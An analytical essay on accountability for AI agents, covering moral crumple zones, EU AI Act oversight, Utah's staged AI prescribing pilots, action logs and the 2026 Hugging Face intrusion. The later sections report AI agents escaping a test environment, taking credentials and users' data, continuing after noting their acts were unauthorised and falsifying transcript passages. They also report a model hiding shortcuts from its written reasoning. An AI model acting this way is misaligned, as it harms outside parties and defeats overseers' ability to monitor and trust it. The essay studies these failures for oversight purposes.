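If an insurer gives a reviewer two seconds for each claim, she will be held responsible for every mistake. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people come to take the blame for automated systems they barely control. The term compares the nearest human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

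One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, and other readings misled the operators into concluding that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

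Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots did not understand what was happening. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on this plane. The pilots also had to take over in an emergency after the computer had done most of the flying for long periods, which people do badly.

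Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had months to find the cause before the story became public. Elish expects crumple zones to form when an accident gets wide publicity immediately and the operator seemed to have a chance to prevent it.

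An approval button gives a reviewer the appearance of control. This can damage accountability, because the body holding the institution to account questions the reviewer, who can explain very little, and may never question the manager who decided how many claims she had to review.

Elish was writing about public blame, and legal liability can fall elsewhere. In England, the person harmed may find it easier to recover money from the company if a human reviewer was careless, because vicarious liability covers the reviewer's mistakes but not the AI agent's. The reviewer, however, might lose her job over an arrangement she did not design.

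### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or have them developed, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many used for recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement.

Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. Article 14 names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it.

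Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it does not generally require a person to approve every action. For remote biometric identification, such as identifying people in a crowd by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities.

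These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those used in employment, education and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

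The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias may achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can include a warning in the manual, but the deployer decides whether a reviewer sees 50 cases a day or 5,000. Article 26 does require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, but it is not yet clear whether that will oblige them to give those people enough time.

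### Matching review to the risk

None of this evidence shows that institutions should give up on human review. Much of it concerns reviewers who faced a stream of similar requests or had little reason to care about the result. An institution can avoid this by saving people's attention for decisions in which a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. The insurer might divide its agent's work like this:

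| Action | Result of a mistake | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a missing receipt | A short delay | Monthly sample |
| Pay a claim under £200 | A small loss to the insurer | Daily sample |
| Refuse a claim | The customer loses money and may not appeal | Approval before the letter goes out |
| Refuse to fly an injured customer home | Possibly permanent harm | A doctor decides, with the agent's file as one source |

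If the last two rows account for 150 actions a day, two reviewers would have nearly five minutes for each action. They would also be answering questions people can reasonably judge, such as whether a policy covers a broken ankle. As evidence about the agent accumulates, the insurer could move some actions to lighter review.

Help from another AI system may not make reviewers more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI system that is usually right, and finds that it is hard to give them useful help. One sensible precaution would be to have reviewers record their own view of a claim before they see the agent's. This takes longer, so it is practical only if they have few cases.

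Sorting by risk can fail too, because harmless-looking actions can add up to serious harm. The agent might ask for one more receipt whenever a customer writes in poor English. Each request is reasonable and delays the customer by a few days, but many of those customers may give up. A reviewer who looked at the requests one at a time could approve all of them and never notice the pattern.

### Answering for limits set in advance

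*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. The head of a research group has an AI agent that manages her correspondence and declines meetings she has no time for. Each refusal makes sense, since the slot is taken or the request came late. But over a week, most refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She considers mentoring one of her main duties and would never have chosen that result.

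Checking every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent. Baum and colleagues would instead have her do much of her oversight before it starts work. She writes down four kinds of things:

- Purposes. The agent should keep her correspondence moving and protect her time for research.
- Boundaries. It must not send unpublished manuscripts outside the group.
- Considerations. Where the rules do not settle a case, her duty to her students counts for more than a journalist's deadline.
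- Escalation triggers. It must ask her before it declines the same student twice.

The agent then works within these terms. She regularly looks for patterns in what it did and revises the terms when she finds something she dislikes. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. It goes further than the hotel's permission, which gave the purchasing agent little guidance on how to choose among permitted orders. It also includes approval, since the triggers determine when the agent must stop and ask.

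Under this approach, she must answer for what the agent does within her area of responsibility, even if she was not at fault. Baum and colleagues separate this duty to answer from blame. If a student complains, the research head owes him an explanation. She might justify the refusals, or admit that her instructions were inadequate but show that she could not reasonably have known this. She is open to blame only if she can do neither.

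The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people cannot be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to avoid, and that nobody can avoid a harm they could not foresee. Baum and colleagues reply that the person who set the terms did have an opportunity, because she could have taken precautions against that type of harm when she set them. This reply is persuasive if she owes only an explanation, but much less so if she must also accept blame or pay compensation, and Baum and colleagues leave compensation as a separate question. Their proposal therefore helps with the part of Matthias's responsibility gap that matters most for accountability, because someone owes an account of the harm even when nobody deserves blame for it.

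Overseeing an agent through written terms and regular inspections has several limits, most of which Baum and colleagues acknowledge. These measures can become a show of control, just as approvals can. They also take time that a busy manager may not have. People affected by the agent need a recognised right to complain and the means to use it, and good instructions alone do not provide either.

The account covers only one person supervising her own agents, which is its most important limit for institutions. Baum and colleagues say it would need further work to cover several people sharing oversight, or an organisation acting as the supervisor. At a bank, the risk team might set the boundaries, the product team the purposes and a supplier the default triggers. List's argument that a company can itself be responsible suggests one way to extend the account, but the bank would still have to decide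 who appears before the regulator to explain the terms as a whole.

Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14. The approach probably could not satisfy Article 14 by itself, because overseers must be able to monitor and stop a high-risk system while it runs. They present it as an addition to such monitoring.

The approach also depends on the agent following its terms. If the research head writes sensible terms and the agent ignores them, Baum and colleagues argue that the agent's provider must answer for the failure. They cite *Agents of Chaos*, in which agents obeyed strangers and disclosed private information, as a sign that current systems often fall short. They conclude that an institution should wait to use a high-risk agent until the agent can reliably follow the limits people set for it.

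## How much evidence should come before autonomy

An institution that waits until an agent is reliable has to decide what evidence would show that. Advice on AI agents usually discusses this in terms of trust, which is a useful word if it means justified reliance on a system for a stated task under stated conditions. A clinic might have good reason to trust a system to choose a cream for an adult with mild acne who has sent clear photographs, but that is no reason to rely on the same system for a child, or for a rash.

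Trust in this sense differs from confidence, which a good demonstration can quickly produce, and from familiarity, which comes from use. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the head of Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions in the state, describes repeat use as "off the charts". Patients who come back presumably find the service convenient, but few of them could tell whether a renewal was medically sound.

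### Utah's acne pilot

The usual way to build trust is staged autonomy. People first check every decision before it takes effect, then check decisions afterwards, then check only a sample. If something goes wrong, the system goes back a stage under a set rule. Utah's one-year pilot with the company Nolla Health, which began in October 2026, has all of these parts.

An adult with acne can scan her face with a phone, answer a questionnaire and get a first prescription from Nolla's AI system within about 15 minutes. The company says no American state regulator had previously allowed an AI system to issue a first prescription. The system chooses from a short list of creams and other skin treatments, and cannot prescribe pills. Under rules the state calls hard stops, it must block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne.

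The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and the company's account, which Leib (2026), in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, reports, describe the stages:

- Supervised trial. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before it goes out. This lasts at least four weeks.
- Review afterwards. The system issues prescriptions directly to up to 500 patients, and a doctor reviews every case at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
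- Sampling. A doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month, as well as every case with a side effect.
- Going back. Nolla must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The system then stops prescribing by itself, and doctors review everything again.

Press reports differ on how often reviews take place. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), for example, describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third.

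To advance, the system must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time, miss no hard stops, and cause no serious adverse events. The state must also approve in writing. If the system misses a benchmark, it stays at its current stage, however long the pilot has been running.

The rule for going back a stage is hard to keep. Suppose Nolla grows to 10,000 prescriptions a month. At two minutes each, checking a tenth of them takes about 33 hours of doctors' time, and checking all of them takes about 333. If the company has kept only enough doctors to check the sample, going back a stage means turning most patients away, which gives the company a reason to argue that an adverse event was not severe.

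Every prescription also goes out under the name and licence of a doctor, the prescriber of record. By the third stage she may have seen only one in ten of them, so she could become another of Elish's crumple zones. The state has partly guarded against this. Nolla must carry insurance that covers the AI system's mistakes or insure itself, and its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) bars it from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service.

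### What a clean record proves

If the system fails in each case with probability *p*, independently of the other cases, the chance of seeing *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls as *p* rises, so setting it to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a run, known as the 95% upper bound. The bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

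| Cases without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a month at that rate, with 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. But after 100 clean cases, nobody can tell a system that almost never fails from one that would fail 300 patients a month. Whether that matters depends on how much harm each failure does. Giving 300 people a cream that is slightly too weak might be acceptable, especially if doctors make the same mistake as often, but giving 300 people chemical burns would not be.

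A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, so one failure in 500 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 1%, or 95 patients a month.

Utah requires doctors to agree with the AI system on at least 95% of prescriptions. If they dispute five of the first 100, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%, or 1,000 disputed prescriptions in a month with 10,000. Most of those disputes would probably be minor, and doctors also disagree with one another. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* therefore expects companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI system alongside how often they disagree among themselves. This is fairer than a fixed percentage, although a system that matches doctors' judgement can also share their mistakes.

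Whether a system meets a threshold for agreement with doctors also depends on how agreement is counted. In the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI system recommended. A second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information, and at least one doctor supported 97% of all the recommended renewals. Reviewing only the disputed cases again can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The system would miss a 95% threshold like Nolla's on the first figure but meet it on the second.

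Sampling raises a similar problem when there are few patients. If Nolla issues 200 prescriptions in a month, a 10% sample contains 20. Even if the failure rate had risen to 3%, more than half of such samples would contain no failures. A fixed minimum number of checks would be safer than a percentage.

### Where the inference breaks

The 3/*n* bound is valid only if future cases resemble past ones and reviewers notice every failure. Neither is a safe assumption for an AI agent in ordinary use.

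A trial can miss rare but severe harm even when both assumptions hold. If one patient in 2,000 has a dangerous reaction that a careful doctor would have prevented, a trial of 500 patients has a 78% chance of missing it. At 10,000 prescriptions a month, the reaction would injure about five people every month. The monthly sample would include at least one of the five less than half the time, so Utah's requirement that doctors review every reported side effect is the more useful safeguard.

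A system's past record is also less informative when conditions change. A phone maker might release a camera that smooths skin automatically, making acne look milder than it is. Thousands of scans would then be wrong in the same way, and nobody could have predicted this from the earlier record. A record can also include many cases of one kind and few of another. Doctronic's system, which may renew about 190 different drugs, was originally eligible for the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total. If 240 of those had been for blood pressure and ten for depression, the depression renewals could have had a failure rate as high as 26%, even with no failures among the ten. The state has since changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs.

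A system's average performance with honest patients is a poor guide to its performance against attackers, who look for the cases in which it fails. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that outside testers who tried to break Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. A patient with no malicious intent could also get around a system's safeguards. For example, if Nolla's app turns her away because she is pregnant, she could start again and give a different answer.

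Reviewers can miss many failures, which makes the record look better than it is. If they notice a fraction *d* of failures, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). If they notice half, the upper bound on the failure rate after 500 apparently clean cases is 1.2%, or 120 patients a month. Having two doctors review each case helps, provided that they don't both miss the same failures, as they might if a photograph is misleading.

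### When the model changes

TechTarget's account of the Doctronic results, *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, mentions a proposal by Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine, to license clinical AI systems much as states license doctors. A doctor's licence remains useful because she is still the person who passed the exams, but a company can replace the model behind an AI system overnight and keep the name, which weakens the comparison.

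Smaller changes to a system matter as well. Doctronic's system passed 28% of requests to a doctor instead of recommending a renewal, and doctors thought it overcautious in 31% of those cases. One of the company's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The state is right not to rush this, because the safety record comes from the cautious version, and a less cautious one would approve requests that the old version left to doctors. The legal scholar Michelle Mello has warned of this sort of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after approval and the change gets less scrutiny than the original tool did.

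Replacing the model would invalidate more of the record. Suppose Nolla moved its app to a cheaper model after 600 good cases. Any fixed rule that blocks pregnant patients could stay in place, and the old cases would still be evidence that it works. But the choice of cream for a particular face would now come from a model that had never been used on a patient, so *n* for that judgement would be back at zero, even though patients would see the same app.

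Starting again after every update would be slow. An institution that wanted 30,000 clean cases at 10,000 a month would need three months to collect them, and if the supplier updated the model every three months, the record would be out of date as soon as it was complete. A faster approach is to keep the old cases and test each new version on them before release. Nolla could feed the first 600 patients' scans and answers to an updated system and compare its choices with the doctors' decisions. This works less well for an agent that asks its own follow-up questions, because the new version might ask something that no past patient answered. It also cannot reveal problems that none of those patients had. A sensible compromise would be to go back one stage after a major update and return quickly if the results are still good.

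### Who should judge the evidence

The doctors who reviewed Doctronic's decisions during those five months worked for Doctronic, so the evidence came from the staff of a company that wanted to advance. That does not make their judgements wrong. The state has since started an independent review.

It did so after a dispute with the state's medical licensing board. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, complaining that they had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor still reviewed every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. This was a reasonable answer for the first stage, but it would not have justified moving to the second. The board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the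 state's AI office before they are approved.

That office must both foster innovation and protect the public, so it is not wholly disinterested. But it sees monthly reports, audits the main figures, and can end a pilot at any time. It can relax only Utah's rules, however. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs review by the US Food and Drug Administration, which would apply its own standard of evidence.

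Utah's rules limit how far a company can evaluate its own system. A company may propose safety benchmarks, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates the profession must approve them before anyone signs an agreement. Outside auditors and academic health organisations examine de-identified records of the system's decisions and test its safeguards. The office also expects companies to publish when they moved to each new stage and the results that justified the move, so that doctors and patients can judge whether it was premature.

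A bank that buys a lending agent may have to make such demands itself, because the supplier holds most of the test results and wants the sale. The bank could insist on agreeing the benchmark before the trial starts and seeing individual decisions as well as the summary. A buyer who saw only Doctronic's 97% figure, for example, would not learn that the first doctor had wanted more information in 9% of cases. An outside judge needs independence, access to that kind of detail, and the power to hold the system back if the evidence is poor.

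### Whether trust can come first

An obvious objection to demanding trust before autonomy is that only autonomous operation can show how an AI system performs alone. A supervised trial measures how the system and its supervisors perform together. Patients may also answer more carefully when they expect a doctor to read their answers, and a pharmacist may look harder at a prescription during a trial that has been in the news.

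The objection fails because an institution can grant autonomy a little at a time. After 100 clean cases, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, the next 500 patients would see about 15 failures, most of them probably the wrong cream, and a doctor would look at each case within a week or so. If all 500 cases go well, the highest plausible failure rate falls to 0.6%. The state would have learned how the system performs without prior approval while exposing a small number of people to a modest risk. Going straight to 10,000 patients a month could have caused up to 300 failures in the first month to learn much the same thing. A spending cap on a purchasing agent similarly limits how much money an institution can lose while it learns how the agent performs. So it makes sense to require evidence before each increase in autonomy, but little sense to require certainty before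 allowing any.

Acne is a favourable case because a bad choice of cream usually shows within weeks, a doctor can correct it, and the patients have given informed consent. Many institutional decisions lack one or more of these features. A payments agent could send a fraudster the money of someone who never agreed to take part in a trial. A bad loan may take years to default, so a bank that reviewed its lending agent after eight weeks would know very little about whether its loans were good. The bank could test the agent on old applications whose outcomes it already knows, but those come only from people who got a loan, and a new agent might lend to people the bank used to refuse.

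## Records and explanations of what a system did

Suppose a bank's AI agent lends £8,000 to a fraudster who has applied in the name of a nurse. She has never dealt with the bank, and first hears of the loan two years later, when a debt collector writes to her. If she asks the bank to explain, it has three questions to answer:

- Which system acted, and for whom? The agent's registered identity and its permission should show this.
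- What did it do? The bank can answer this if it kept a good record at the time.
- Why did it do it? This is much harder, because the decision came out of a neural network that nobody can read directly.

### What an action log should contain

An action log records what an agent did, on whose authority, with what inputs and results. An adequate entry for the nurse's loan would look something like this:

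| Field | Entry for this loan | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Action number | L-20931 | Lets everyone refer to the same act |
| Time | 3 March, 14:02:11 | Allows comparison with other systems' records |
| Agent and version | Lending agent, with its model, instructions and tools as of 1 March | Shows which system acted |
| Authority | Head of credit's permission of 1 February, for loans up to £10,000 | Shows who allowed it |
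| Requester | Online applicant, identified from a passport photo | Shows who asked, and how the bank checked |
| Inputs | Payslips, bank statements, credit report | Lets an investigator repeat the decision |
| Rules | Lending policy, version 12 | Gives a forum a standard to judge by |
| Checks | Fraud filter passed, no human review | Shows who or what could have stopped it |
| Act | Paid £8,000 to an account ending 417 | Shows what changed |
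| Result | Payment system confirmed the transfer at 14:02:15 | Confirms the act from a second source |
| People affected | The named borrower, no notice sent | Shows who may need redress |
| Corrections | None | Shows what the bank did afterwards |

Many logs cover only the act and its result. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten governance practitioners and other experts at companies that are expanding their use of AI agents. The interviewees also wanted to know the context in which an agent acted, including who the user was, how the agent had proved its identity and which permissions were active. The bank can't reliably look up the permissions later, because the head of credit may have changed the limit since.

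The bank should hold the log, since it owes the explanation, but neither the agent nor the team that runs it should be able to edit the entries. Each entry could go directly to a store controlled by the bank's internal auditors, where entries can be added but not changed. The bank could also send an outside body a daily digital fingerprint of the log, a short code computed from its contents. If anyone altered an old entry, the log would no longer match the fingerprint. The model's supplier holds some of the evidence, such as which version was running, so the contract should require the supplier to keep that evidence and hand it over.

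How long an institution should keep an AI agent's logs depends on how late a dispute can arise. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, which would be far too short for some loan disputes. In England, a lender or borrower generally has six years to sue for breach of contract. If an agent issues a five-year loan and the borrower misses the last payment, someone could still bring a claim 11 years after the agent paid out the money.

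Keeping everything for 11 years would create a large store of payslips and bank statements that staff could misuse or hackers could steal. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the basic entry for the full period and delete the applicant's documents once the loan is repaid without a dispute. If a loan goes unpaid or somebody complains, the bank should keep everything until the matter is over.

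### Why a model's written reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A model that approves a bank loan might write: "Identity check passed. Income covers repayments. Approve." This looks like the note a loan officer would leave in a file, so the bank may be tempted to give it to a regulator as the reason for the approval.

A model generates an explanation of its decision the same way it generates any other text. The explanation can omit something that influenced the decision, such as the professional layout of a forged payslip, or include a consideration that made no difference.

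Training can make a model's written reasoning less revealing. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

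A deployer may not have the agent's full reasoning. Google's models return only the final output by default, though developers can ask for summaries of the reasoning, according to its developer guide *Gemini thinking*. Google Cloud warns that a model may answer some requests without returning any reasoning. Asking the agent for its reasons afterwards, as Crane did at PocketOS, only produces new text, not a record of the original reasoning.

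The reasoning is still worth keeping. Practitioners told Elsayed and Jones that records of an agent's reasoning and tool use were a "gold-mine" for debugging. An engineer can treat the text as a hypothesis and test it. The text is more informative when it reveals a problem than when it doesn't. If the agent wrote that the name on the payslip looked wrong and then approved the loan, the bank has a serious problem to explain. But the absence of such a remark is poor evidence that the agent noticed nothing.

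People also misremember or invent their reasons, but a regulator can question a loan officer, compare her answers with what her colleagues say, and penalise her for lying.

### Causes and justifications

The bank can investigate the cause without relying on what the agent wrote. It could run the application again with the same model and documents, changing only the layout of the payslips. It would need to test each layout many times, because a model's output can vary between runs. If the agent approved the application in 180 of 200 runs with the original layout and 60 of 200 with a plainer one, the layout affected its decisions. The bank can do this only if it kept the inputs and the supplier still offers that version of the model.

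A causal explanation of why a bank's AI agent made a loan does not justify the loan. A justification gives reasons that a forum can assess against a standard, such as a lending policy or a statute. "The payslips looked professional" might accurately explain why the agent lent the money, but a regulator would still conclude that the bank should have contacted the employer.

The bank might also have a good justification that had nothing to do with the cause of the decision. Suppose it tells another applicant that it refused him because his income was too low. His income may indeed be too low under the bank's policy. But if tests show that the agent would have approved someone with the same income and a different postcode, the stated reason is a pretext, even if nobody at the bank intended one.

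How much the cause matters depends on what the person wants. The nurse mainly needs the bank to accept that she never borrowed the money, which it can do without knowing what misled the agent. The refused applicant cannot show discrimination without evidence of what affected the decision. A regulator deciding whether the bank may keep using the agent also needs to know the cause, because the same weakness could affect thousands of other loans. Public officials often have a legal duty to give reasons, so a missing justification is a problem even when the decision was right.

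### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system, but did not yet know whose system it was (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, 2026). On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

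Identifying the actor depended on both companies' records. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had left and told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found one of OpenAI's internal addresses during its investigation. A smaller victim with poorer logs might never have learned who was responsible.

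OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents getting unauthorised internet access. On 27 June an alert led responders to the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing two days later. The leaders handling that incident did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. More logging would not have solved this problem, because the people who could stop the tests did not have information OpenAI already held.

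OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's automated monitors of models' reasoning were not running on these tests. It estimates that OpenAI's current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. Some agents had written that their actions were probably unauthorised, but continued anyway. A model's written reasoning can therefore be a useful warning, even though it is weak evidence of why the model acted.

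OpenAI explained the incident in detail. Its technical report, published on 26 August, gives the times of many events to the minute. OpenAI also let outside researchers spend six days at its offices and read about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. This work led to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the work. OpenAI set the dates the review covered and could remove non-public information. METR reports that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

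The review covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. It therefore contains little about why people let the tests continue, which a court or regulator would probably most want to know.

Despite these transcripts, the two reports differ on why the agents did it. OpenAI calls the agents' attempts to find solutions online a primary driver. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The reports also differ on whether the agents tampered with the evidence. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Both findings could be true if they concern different records, but they show why an institution needs a log that its agents cannot write to.

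Authorities can demand answers beyond what a company publishes in a report. By August, 15 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI asking for more details, and Alabama's had issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). California served a subpoena in late September.

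On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had told the state of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, but had refused to give detailed information about all of the incidents. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

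A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September, arguing that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct and asking for a court order to prevent further hacking. OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California instead relies on its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, arguing that the intrusion was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. California's argument concerns decisions that people made, so it depends less on whether the law attributes an agent's acts to its developer. The warnings in May and June should also make it harder for OpenAI to argue that the intrusion was unforeseeable.

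The financial consequences may be small. California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to repay people's losses and stop practices the state considers unfair. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

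OpenAI has already shut down the model mainly responsible and paused some of its training, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. It is also setting clearer rules on who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These changes may do more to prevent another intrusion than a fine would, but OpenAI made them voluntarily and can reverse them.

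Existing reporting rules may not cover incidents like the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's rules may not apply to the unreleased model that carried out most of it. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and ideally let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

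### People who never dealt with the agent

The agents also reached private data belonging to some of Hugging Face's users. Those users had no part in OpenAI's tests, and most could learn what had happened to their data only from one of the companies. Hugging Face promised to contact affected parties directly, and OpenAI says it notified affected organisations.

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined how often public documents about AI agents explain what those agents can do. They chose 63 documents (46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical manuals and governance frameworks). One researcher recorded whether each document clearly described various features of the system.

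| Feature | Documents that clearly described it, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
| Records of what it did | 37 |
| Effects on people other than the user | 30 |
| A check before a consequential act | 6 |
| A way to undo or repair a mistake | 2 |
| A way to challenge an act | 1 |

Only one document gave a clear way to challenge an act, and it was about AI systems in general. Shi and DiFranzo did not separately count the documents that provided for notice, but they observed that a document could acknowledge effects on customers or co-workers without explaining how those people would find out.

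These figures cover only what the documents describe, and the systems may have unpublished safeguards. No second researcher independently checked the coding. Most of the documents were research papers, whose authors had little reason to describe a complaints process. But the other 17 documents followed much the same pattern. Nine clearly described records of the agent's actions, one described a way to challenge them, and none described a way to repair mistakes.

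Companies' priorities may help explain this. Elsayed and Jones, who work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, also drew on a survey of 370 executives. In it, 76.1% rated audit trails critical or highly critical, and 80.2% gave the same rating to automatic blocks on agents that break policy. The practitioners Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted a register of every agent, a card listing each agent's owner and permissions, maps of the connections between agents, and a way to shut an agent down. These measures would help a company manage its agents but would not tell the nurse that she had a loan.

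Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an affected outsider may need only four things: the act that involved her, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible, and a way to get it corrected. The bank could put these in a short letter with the action number, so that she and the bank's staff would be discussing the same log entry. She doesn't need the full log, which might contain other people's data.

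The bank should send the letter to the address on the nurse's credit file, ideally before it pays out the money, because an email to the address on the application would go to the fraudster. At £1 a letter, notifying people about 10,000 loans of £8,000 each would cost £10,000 for £80 million of lending. The delay would be a bigger drawback, because honest borrowers would have to wait for their money.

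Someone with the power to cancel the debt must also deal with the nurse's reply. That person should check the original records, because a summary written by the agent could repeat its mistake. The bank should stop collecting the debt while it investigates, and give her reasons for its decision that she can take to an ombudsman or a court if she disagrees.

The bank would also learn from successful challenges about errors its own checks had missed. But a low number of complaints would not prove that the agent was reliable, because some people would never open the letter and others would pay a debt they did not owe so that the collector would leave them alone.

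## Finance: who answers for trades and payments made by AI

Brokers had to answer for software that acts on its own long before banks had AI agents. Computers have placed orders on stock exchanges for decades, and a trading program can send thousands in a second, too many for a person to approve each one. Regulators therefore had to find ways to hold firms accountable for orders that nobody had individually approved.

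### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later traced the loss to an update of Knight's order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician had copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on.

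When the market opened, customers' orders activated the old function. It should have stopped trading once it filled each order, but Knight had moved the part of the program that kept count, so the server kept buying and selling, turning 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error in the router before trading began. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts. Engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The exchanges cancelled trades in only a few stocks, so Knight bore nearly all of the loss.

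In 2013 Knight agreed to pay the SEC a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had already lost. By then it had needed a $400 million rescue and merged with a rival.

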